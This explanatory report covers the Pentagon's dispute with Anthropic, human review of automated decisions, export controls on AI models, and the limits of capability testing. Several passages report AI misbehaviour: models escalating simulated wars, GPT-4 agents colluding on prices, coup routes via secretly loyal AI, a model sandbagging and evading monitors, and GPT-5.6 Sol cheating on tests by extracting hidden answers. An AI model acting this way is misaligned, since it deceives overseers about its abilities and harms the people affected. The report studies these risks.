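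The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't bar Claude from other agencies. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

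Michael still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have meant the terms for ordinary customers, including weapons manufacturers.

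### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI says the agreement also rules out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it wrote and enforces these limits differently from Anthropic. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports the terms as OpenAI described them.

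| | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses, with two prohibited | Lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model won't independently direct weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Enforcement | Contract only, since Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses the model | OpenAI hosts the model, runs its own classifiers and has cleared staff involved |

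On paper, OpenAI has more technical power to interfere with an operation than Anthropic had, because it can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon's fear of an unreliable supplier should therefore apply to OpenAI at least as much as it did to Anthropic. But OpenAI's limit on weapons follows government policy, so the Pentagon could loosen it by changing that policy. The Pentagon also wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, according to internal records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

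By 1 May eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse classified work because nobody outside could see how the military used the models. Michael said guardrails were negotiable with every company. At least one agreement calls for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission, according to an unnamed person quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

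Two of the eight, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, make open models, which a military could retrain to stop refusing requests. If suppliers' limits become a nuisance, militaries have a good reason to buy open models.

### Rules on human judgement

US policy on autonomous weapons, set by Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but senior officials must review some weapons before the military develops and fields them.

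Nuclear weapons have a stricter rule. The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control that decision. Under either statement, a general could still bring the president a model's assessment of an incoming attack. The president would still give the order, but might have only minutes to judge whether the assessment was right.

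### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models escalate conflicts when they control simulated countries. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns. Each turn, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models have long been obsolete.

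Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an action and separately chose what to do, so it could bluff. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the violence.

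GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline. An army that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines could therefore misjudge how it would behave in a real crisis.

Neither study shows that models are more warlike than people, because neither had people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the two by giving teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, a fictional crisis between the United States and China and having older OpenAI models simulate the teams' responses. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and with how the researchers set up the discussion. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models were a poor guide to how different people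 would act.

Simulations also can't show what would happen if an officer used a model as an adviser. The models in these games made the decisions themselves, whereas an officer would have to accept a model's bad advice before it was acted on. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction, in which crises usually get worse. In Payne's games, random accidents sometimes pushed a move further than the model had chosen, so the rules caused some of the escalation. The results are a good reason not to let current models make such decisions alone, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model should summarise intelligence reports.

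### Do people check the advice?

A human decision-maker adds safety only if they sometimes notice that the model is wrong. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system ran largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

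Israel's war in Gaza provides a more recent but disputed example. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, cited six unnamed intelligence officers and reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person the Lavender system had marked as a militant, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to check each target independently.

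*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice they believed came from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were prone to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might do better. But the result suggests that a short introductory course could lead some officers to trust AI too much.

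### Hiring, dismissal and credit

Companies face the same problem, with lower stakes but many more decisions. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool that partly automates management.

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which restricts how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files and interviews. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate.

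This is better than requiring a signature, because the reviewer needs evidence. But the law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could claim that the system was only one factor among several. The law covers systems that produce "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. Lawyers will probably argue about whether that includes a chatbot's long summary of an employee's record, which could influence a manager just as much.

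The law also leaves out hiring, which a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Human review may be weakest in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates of different races with help from a simulated AI system. They chose the groups at equal rates when they had no system or an unbiased one. When the system favoured one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. These reviewers could see the applications, as the California law would require, but mostly didn't correct the bias.

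The European Union's AI Act treats systems used for hiring, dismissal and consumer credit scoring as high-risk. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the temptation to rely on them too much. But in July the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The EU's older data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied that law to a German credit-scoring company whose scores lenders relied on heavily. By this reasoning, a recommendation can count as the decision itself if the person who receives it nearly always follows it.

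American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. An applicant can then challenge a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, without knowing how the lender's model works.

### Prices that nobody agreed to raise

Human review does less to prevent harm from automated pricing, because each price may look sensible to the manager who approves it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

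The simulated market had few sellers and simple demand, and real managers would sometimes intervene. But if the result holds in real markets, customers would overpay without any agreement for a prosecutor to find. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which doesn't obviously cover separate models that each learn to avoid a price war. New York requires shops to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Disclosure helps customers who can shop elsewhere, but not if every seller's model charges the same high price. Competition authorities could instead test pricing systems against each other in a simulated market, as the researchers did, before companies use them.

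### Exclusive advice and the concentration of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) raise a larger danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought. Anyone seizing power illegally has always needed help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a few leaders could seize power without them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into widely used systems, or a small group could get exclusive access to abilities such as strategic planning, cyberattack and weapons design.

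The Pentagon's request for minimal refusals is worrying because American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a model that rarely refuses removes that check. The law still binds the person who gives the order, as a supporter of the Pentagon would point out, but courts act after the event, and a successful coup might leave nobody able to enforce their rulings.

The argument about exclusive access depends on how far ahead one group gets and for how long. The eight Pentagon agreements are mildly reassuring, because the American military does not rely on a single developer for advice. Open models that trail the best closed ones by months also make a lasting monopoly less likely. But all eight companies serve the same executive branch, and the paper's concern is as much about a president or defence secretary as about a company. In April the White House reportedly blocked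 wider access to Mythos partly to protect the government's own use of it.

Nobody has publicly measured how much a frontier model's strategic advice helps a government or company defeat its opponents. Good advice isn't enough to seize power, since somebody has to carry it out. The danger therefore grows mainly as models move from recommending to acting, especially in armies and police forces. Davidson and colleagues propose giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities, auditing models for hidden loyalties and training them to refuse to help with coups. In the United States, Congress, the courts and independent inspectors could have the same models as the Pentagon. Sharing access seems better than denying strategic advice to everyone, because it would help these institutions detect abuses. It would also mean relying less on companies like Anthropic or OpenAI, whose power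 also worries Davidson and colleagues.

### A ban, a human decision-maker or no limit

A ban is justified if a mistake would be grave and nobody could correct it in time. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the relevant evidence is how often it attacks the wrong ones compared with trained soldiers, in realistic conditions that include jamming and deliberate deception. The case for a ban would weaken if the weapon reliably did better than the soldiers. The ban should stay for nuclear launch, because nobody can run enough realistic tests to establish that a very rare error won't happen.

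Requiring a human decision-maker is the right rule if people catch enough of the model's mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving officers or managers a mixture of sound and deliberately wrong recommendations under normal time pressure. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 50 are unjustified, and reviewers catch 10. The other 40 people lose their jobs wrongly. That is an improvement if managers without the model would have wrongly dismissed 80 people, but a poor result if they would have wrongly dismissed 20. California could require large employers to run such tests and publish the results, because a low rejection rate alone could mean either that the model is accurate or that the reviewers are careless.

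There is little reason to place special limits on uses where people can easily see and reverse mistakes, such as planning maintenance or drafting a routine report. Intelligence summaries need more caution because the reader may never see what the model left out. An army could have analysts regularly compare a sample of summaries with the original reports, and restrict the model only if it often omits something important.

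Restrictions on mass surveillance should not depend on a model's accuracy, because a model that makes no mistakes could do more damage than one that often fails. California already has a law like this for employers, who from January 2027 may not use AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, however well the tools work, though the law has an exception for safety. Congress could likewise decide, without waiting for further tests of Claude, whether the government may use AI to combine commercial data on millions of Americans.

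## Which countries may receive a model, and how long a restriction lasts

A government that wants to keep a model from a rival country has to decide which customers to block. It can base this on a customer's citizenship, location, owners or intended use, or on a list of named organisations. Each of these criteria lets in some dangerous customers and blocks some harmless ones.

| Line | Someone it wrongly admits | Someone it wrongly excludes |
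|---|---|---|
| Nationality | An allied citizen who works for the rival's intelligence service | A scientist who left the rival country years ago |
| Residence | A spy in London, or anyone who disguises their location | An American reporter in Beijing |
| Ownership | A front company with local shareholders | A Singapore firm that makes hospital software and has a Chinese parent |
| End use | Anyone who lies convincingly about their purpose | A researcher whose harmless project resembles weapons work |
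| End user | A new group that isn't on the list yet | The children's hospital of a listed university |

Developers mostly restrict access by location and ownership. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China and began blocking traffic from there in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't sell there either, and in September 2025 it excluded any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries. It argued that the law in such countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A company with a 49% Chinese stake passes this test, though it may face similar pressure.

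GTG-1002, the hacking group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, was using Claude that same month. The bans are probably better at stopping Chinese software companies than Chinese spies, whose job includes hiding their location.

### Handing over a model or answering from home

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", because an engineer who learns how to make a turbine blade can take that knowledge home. The law treats the export as going to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Foreigners who hold a US green card are exempt.

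This idea suits model weights fairly well, since an employee who can copy the weights can take the whole model. It suits hosted access badly, because an employee who can only type in questions gets answers but doesn't learn how to build or run the model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic nevertheless covered foreigners who had only hosted access.

A country loses control of a model when its companies export the weights, but not when they run the model on servers at home and send only its answers abroad. A single answer can still do harm, and millions of answers can help train a competing model.

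In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The rule did not cover open-weight models, and it largely exempted companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Germany and Japan but not Poland, Portugal or Switzerland. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, partly because the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. In June 2026, it told Anthropic to get a licence for every foreign user, including those from allied countries.

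### What China proposes to control

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, count six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

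One of China's proposed export bans covers AI that generates malicious code or alters it to escape detection. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), this ban applies to technology that meets set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Companies also couldn't export models trained on China's "core data" or powerful agents for highly sensitive government and military settings. The draft's biomedical section would also ban exporting methods of making pathogens more dangerous by altering their genes or passing them from host to host, much as the bird flu researchers did.

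AI that finds software vulnerabilities would need only a licence if it meets certain benchmarks. This rule resembles the distinction developers make between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and it has the same problem when one model can do both.

A company would also need a licence to export a large model's core technology, such as its weights, source code or training methods, if the model crosses any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026) examined which Chinese models cross at least one.

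| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ training operations | No released model; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Understates models that use only part of their weights at a time |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models | A developer can stop just below it |
| World top ten | Depends on the ranking | The draft doesn't say which rankings count |

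The first figure is the one in Biden's abandoned rule. China needs another test because its developers are short of chips and often build models that activate only a small share of their parameters (the numbers in the weights) for each piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of one). One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters and, going by its name, 95 billion of them are active. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the training took 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the first threshold. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would have needed about 5 × 10²⁶.

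The top-ten test is the vaguest. Models can be ranked by overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or how many requests they receive worldwide, so a mediocre but popular model might need a licence. Its advantage over the fixed numbers is that, according to Akin, only a model's rank at the time of export counts, so a model drops out as better ones overtake it. The fixed numbers will apply to more models every year. Alibaba, for example, plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

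### Who could still use a restricted Chinese model

Foreigners could go on using even the largest Chinese models over the internet. Jincheng Tongda & Neal compare different ways of supplying the same restricted model:

| What the foreign customer gets | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers from a model in China, through an app, a website or the customer's own software | No export licence |
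| A reduced version that runs on a phone or computer | No export licence |
| Answers from a copy in the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export, but the licence may be automatic |
| The weights, to run independently | An export that needs a licence |

AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which ranks in the world's top ten but is exempt because DeepSeek has published its weights. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it isn't exempt. Companies could also get automatic licences to publish new restricted models. Akin mentions automatic licences only for restricted technologies, so a company presumably couldn't newly publish a banned one.

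The commerce ministry says the AI controls are meant to keep the technology safe and under human control. That plausibly explains the ban on malicious code, but it explains the model thresholds less well, because a foreign criminal could still use a restricted model online or download it once it was open. The thresholds do more to protect intellectual property. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that China prefers to keep research at home while selling access and operations abroad. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, likewise says that updating the catalogue keeps foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

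One rule took effect immediately, on 16 October: companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or come under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects the rule with Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale this year through an investment review. Under the new catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company moved to Singapore first.

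The registration rule hasn't stopped open releases. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models and licensed technology abroad, according to Chinese state media quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. A source told Reuters that researchers at other laboratories had asked for guidance on whether the rules allowed them to train or run models on foreign-owned servers abroad.

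In November, after Chinese developers had begun to reduce their models' cyber abilities, Ding and Anderson reported that China's economic planning agency was speeding up new AI safety standards. The comment period on the catalogue ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. The ministries took 194 days to turn their previous draft, from January 2025, into the final version described in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At that pace, the new catalogue would be ready in late April 2027.

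### Why allies want a guarantee

Allied governments have reason to want assured access, meaning a promise that the supplier's government won't suddenly cut them off. Although nobody had accused Canada of wrongdoing, the June order took Fable 5 away from Canadian and Japanese customers as well as Chinese intelligence officers.

Another argument for giving allies access is that they need it to defend themselves. Their hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and criminals can attack them from anywhere. Suppose attackers get a model 120 days after its first users, and repairs take 90 days. A country that waits 60 days for access finishes its repairs on day 150, so it is exposed for 30 days. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some American models before release, which helps officials understand the danger, but British hospitals need more than test results to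 patch their systems.

Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no frontier developer, have less to bargain with. They can build on hosted American models and accept the risk that June's events will recur, or they can use open Chinese models. China also wants to be seen as a reliable supplier. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes a promise of easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Trump is also seeking closer AI cooperation with India, Australia and Japan.

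Some Americans want assured access to the other side's models too. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, says nearly 200 US start-ups have urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models.

Each country guaranteed access to a model adds people who could leak it, and a government that promises never to withdraw access gives up a means of pressure. Some of this could be avoided if the developer kept the weights and served allies from its own computers, while its government promised several months' notice of any withdrawal, except in emergencies that it defined in advance.

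### Why exclude a rival

The best argument for excluding a rival country is that vetting its citizens may not help. A Chinese security firm could be honest about its work and still have to hand its account to the state, since China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. The developer cannot check what happens afterwards. If a model gives an army or a spy agency a real advantage, the developer has good reason to keep it from a likely opponent, even if that means excluding many harmless customers.

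Excluding a rival country may also make its hackers' attacks harder to notice, a drawback that supporters of exclusion rarely mention. Hackers who can't use American models may move to ones that no American company monitors, though their attacks might then be weaker. Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because the group used Claude, whereas DeepSeek couldn't watch or stop the hackers who ran copies of its open model.

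Rivals can retaliate as well. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States and from obtaining chips through Singapore and several other countries. The next day Beijing threatened countermeasures. The draft catalogue would give Beijing new countermeasures, since it covers designs for advanced AI chips and memory as well as models.

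### How long a rival stays behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It combines many tests into one index and measures how long open models take to match a closed model's score. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks is fairly similar, at four to seven months. However, an open model can match a closed model's score and still be less reliable.

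By another Epoch estimate, Chinese models, whether open or closed, were on average about seven months behind American ones between 2023 and January 2026, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. All these figures are measured from a model's release, so if a developer has already used the model internally for two months, its actual lead is two months longer.

None of this shows how much of the gap comes from restrictions. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, and their largest training runs have used about a fifth as many operations as the American and Chinese thresholds. Controls on chips may therefore do more to keep a rival behind than controls on who can query a model.

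Distillation works against both. A company opens many accounts, often through resellers, and sends prompts that draw out the ability it wants to copy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic had already banned users in China, so if its account is right, the ban failed to keep out three of the country's best-known developers.

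The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the companies gained. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 35 trillion in the Qwen example. But a model learns general knowledge from the bulk of its training data, and a small set of good answers can teach it a particular skill, such as writing exploits. Experiments could provide better evidence of the gain than accusations do. A laboratory could train two copies of a model, one with a rival's answers and one without, and measure how many months of progress the answers added.

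In Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accuses Washington of double standards. It also says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Both complaints could be fair, but using fraudulent accounts would still be unacceptable. Strict tiered access should make distillation harder, because a developer can watch 50 known partners far more closely than millions of customers.

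Theft would end the delay at once. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. Both leaks came from people with permission to have the weights, which suggests that spies may not need to break in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the think tank RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and concludes that developers can't yet reliably stop the most capable states.

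No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has, because a competent thief would copy the weights and keep quiet. A single-source report in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos remains unproven.

### What a few months are worth

A four-month delay most helps those who can finish something in that time, such as a software company that fixes its own products quickly. An army that takes years to buy equipment and train soldiers would barely have begun to use a new model before its rival had a similar one.

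Intelligence agencies may gain the most. An agency that uses a model to get into a foreign network during those months can stay there long after the other side has caught up. A short lead in offensive cyber capability can therefore have lasting effects, and the other side has as much reason to fear those effects as to want the same model.

Developers gain four months of sales without an equal competitor. They can also use the model to build the next one, so a rival may match each model four months later and still never catch up. A short delay is therefore more valuable than its length suggests to a country that wants to stay ahead. However, it doesn't protect a hospital from attackers who now have the capabilities of last spring's models.

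These restrictions harm people in the excluded countries. Each time a better model comes out, a Chinese cancer researcher goes without it for four months, and so does a Polish one if officials choose the excluded countries carelessly.

### The encryption precedent

The United States restricted encryption exports in this way for most of the 1990s. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but could easily export only versions with short keys, usually 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

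These controls did little to keep encryption from determined foreigners. PGP, a free program that Philip Zimmermann wrote to encrypt email, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Later versions left the country legally as source code in printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

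The controls worked much better on people who used whatever came with their computer. Foreigners who downloaded the Netscape browser got the 40-bit version unless they went looking for something stronger. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of its keys in eight days using spare computers at his institute and two universities. A spy agency could presumably have done it much faster. The restriction gave American intelligence years of easier access to ordinary foreign traffic, but it also left people abroad with weaker protection when they shopped or banked online.

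Restrictions should be more effective on models than on encryption. A competent programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre and skills that few companies have. A developer that keeps its weights private can also refuse a foreign user's next request, whereas nobody could stop a foreign user from running a copy of PGP. If the developer releases the weights, it loses this control, and the model becomes closely comparable to PGP.

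The US government allowed exports of strong retail encryption in January 2000, but the weak export versions stayed in use. In 2015 researchers found that an eavesdropper could trick modern browsers and servers into using the old export keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reports that one such attack worked on 8.4% of the million most popular websites, including American ones. Officials who restrict a model could at least plan for the restriction to end. For instance, a licence requirement could lapse once an open-weight model has the same ability, because the requirement would then mainly burden people who obey it.

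## What tests can and cannot show about a model's danger

Capability thresholds, tiered access and licence requirements that lapse once an open model has caught up all depend on tests of what models can do. The last requires measuring both the licensed model and the open one. But people often use the same test result to support quite different claims, and a test that is good evidence for one claim may be almost irrelevant to another.

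### Four claims about danger

Developers, officials and critics use tests to support four claims: that a model can do something harmful, that people do it better with the model than without, that the model tends to do it when nobody has asked, and that the safeguards prevent it.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | Set the model the task with its safeguards off and plenty of time and tools | Whether the public could get the same result |
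| People do it better with the model | Randomly give some people the model and others only their usual tools | Whether other people, or users of later models, would gain more |
| The model tends to do it unasked | Give the model a legitimate goal and a chance to misbehave | Whether it would behave the same way elsewhere |
| The safeguards prevent it | Have skilled attackers try to get past the safeguards | Whether attackers with more time would succeed |

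When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had two OpenAI models take over its hardened network, it tested the models' own ability. Help Net Security notes that the test didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker. The Boston trial measured how much AI helped beginners with laboratory work in biology, and found no clear benefit.

Evaluators can't easily test ability and safeguards in the same run. They switch the safeguards off to measure ability, because a capable model that refuses the task would look incapable. To test the safeguards, they leave the safeguards on and count how often attackers get through. Gray Swan, a company that tests models' resistance to attack, did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15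 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Ten runs or three thousand

In April, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's small simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, a success rate of 30%. Luck can easily distort the result of only ten attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would succeed three or more times in one such test out of 40, and three or fewer successes would be equally rare for a model with a true rate of 65.2%.

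A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version, which gives a confidence interval of 26% to 88%. Two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. The uncertainty matters less when the question is whether a model can do the task at all. Even if each attempt had only a 7% chance of success, an attacker who could make 30 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

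Showing that a model almost never does something takes many runs. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model exceeds its instructions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n independent runs would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995. So the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. To allow for one failure, it needs about 4,700.

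The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on the hardened network cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a model that carried out a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times daily.

The formula also requires the runs to resemble the model's real work. A developer that repeats one task 3,000 times learns little about how the model handles other tasks.

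### Abilities that testers miss

Models work on long tasks using a scaffold, software that gives them tools and lets them proceed step by step. Testers choose the scaffold, write the instructions and usually limit the computing power. If they do any of this badly, a capable model will score poorly. AISI found that raising the limits on computing power changed how capable the models appeared and how fast frontier AI seemed to be advancing.

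GPT-6 Astra's median run on the hardened network took 42.6 hours, so if AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of that model's successes as failures. AISI says, according to Engadget, that its results show the models' minimum capabilities, and a better scaffold or a human helper could improve them.

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests and evade its monitors, the model could do so without the monitors catching it. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can sandbag but not that it tends to. Still, the result makes a low score less reassuring, because a tester who relied on those monitors might not notice the sandbagging.

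### Cheating

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026) ran into this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

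| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed the task honestly without the shortcut, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

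METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other models. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied, so its independent test contributed less to the conclusion than readers might assume. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

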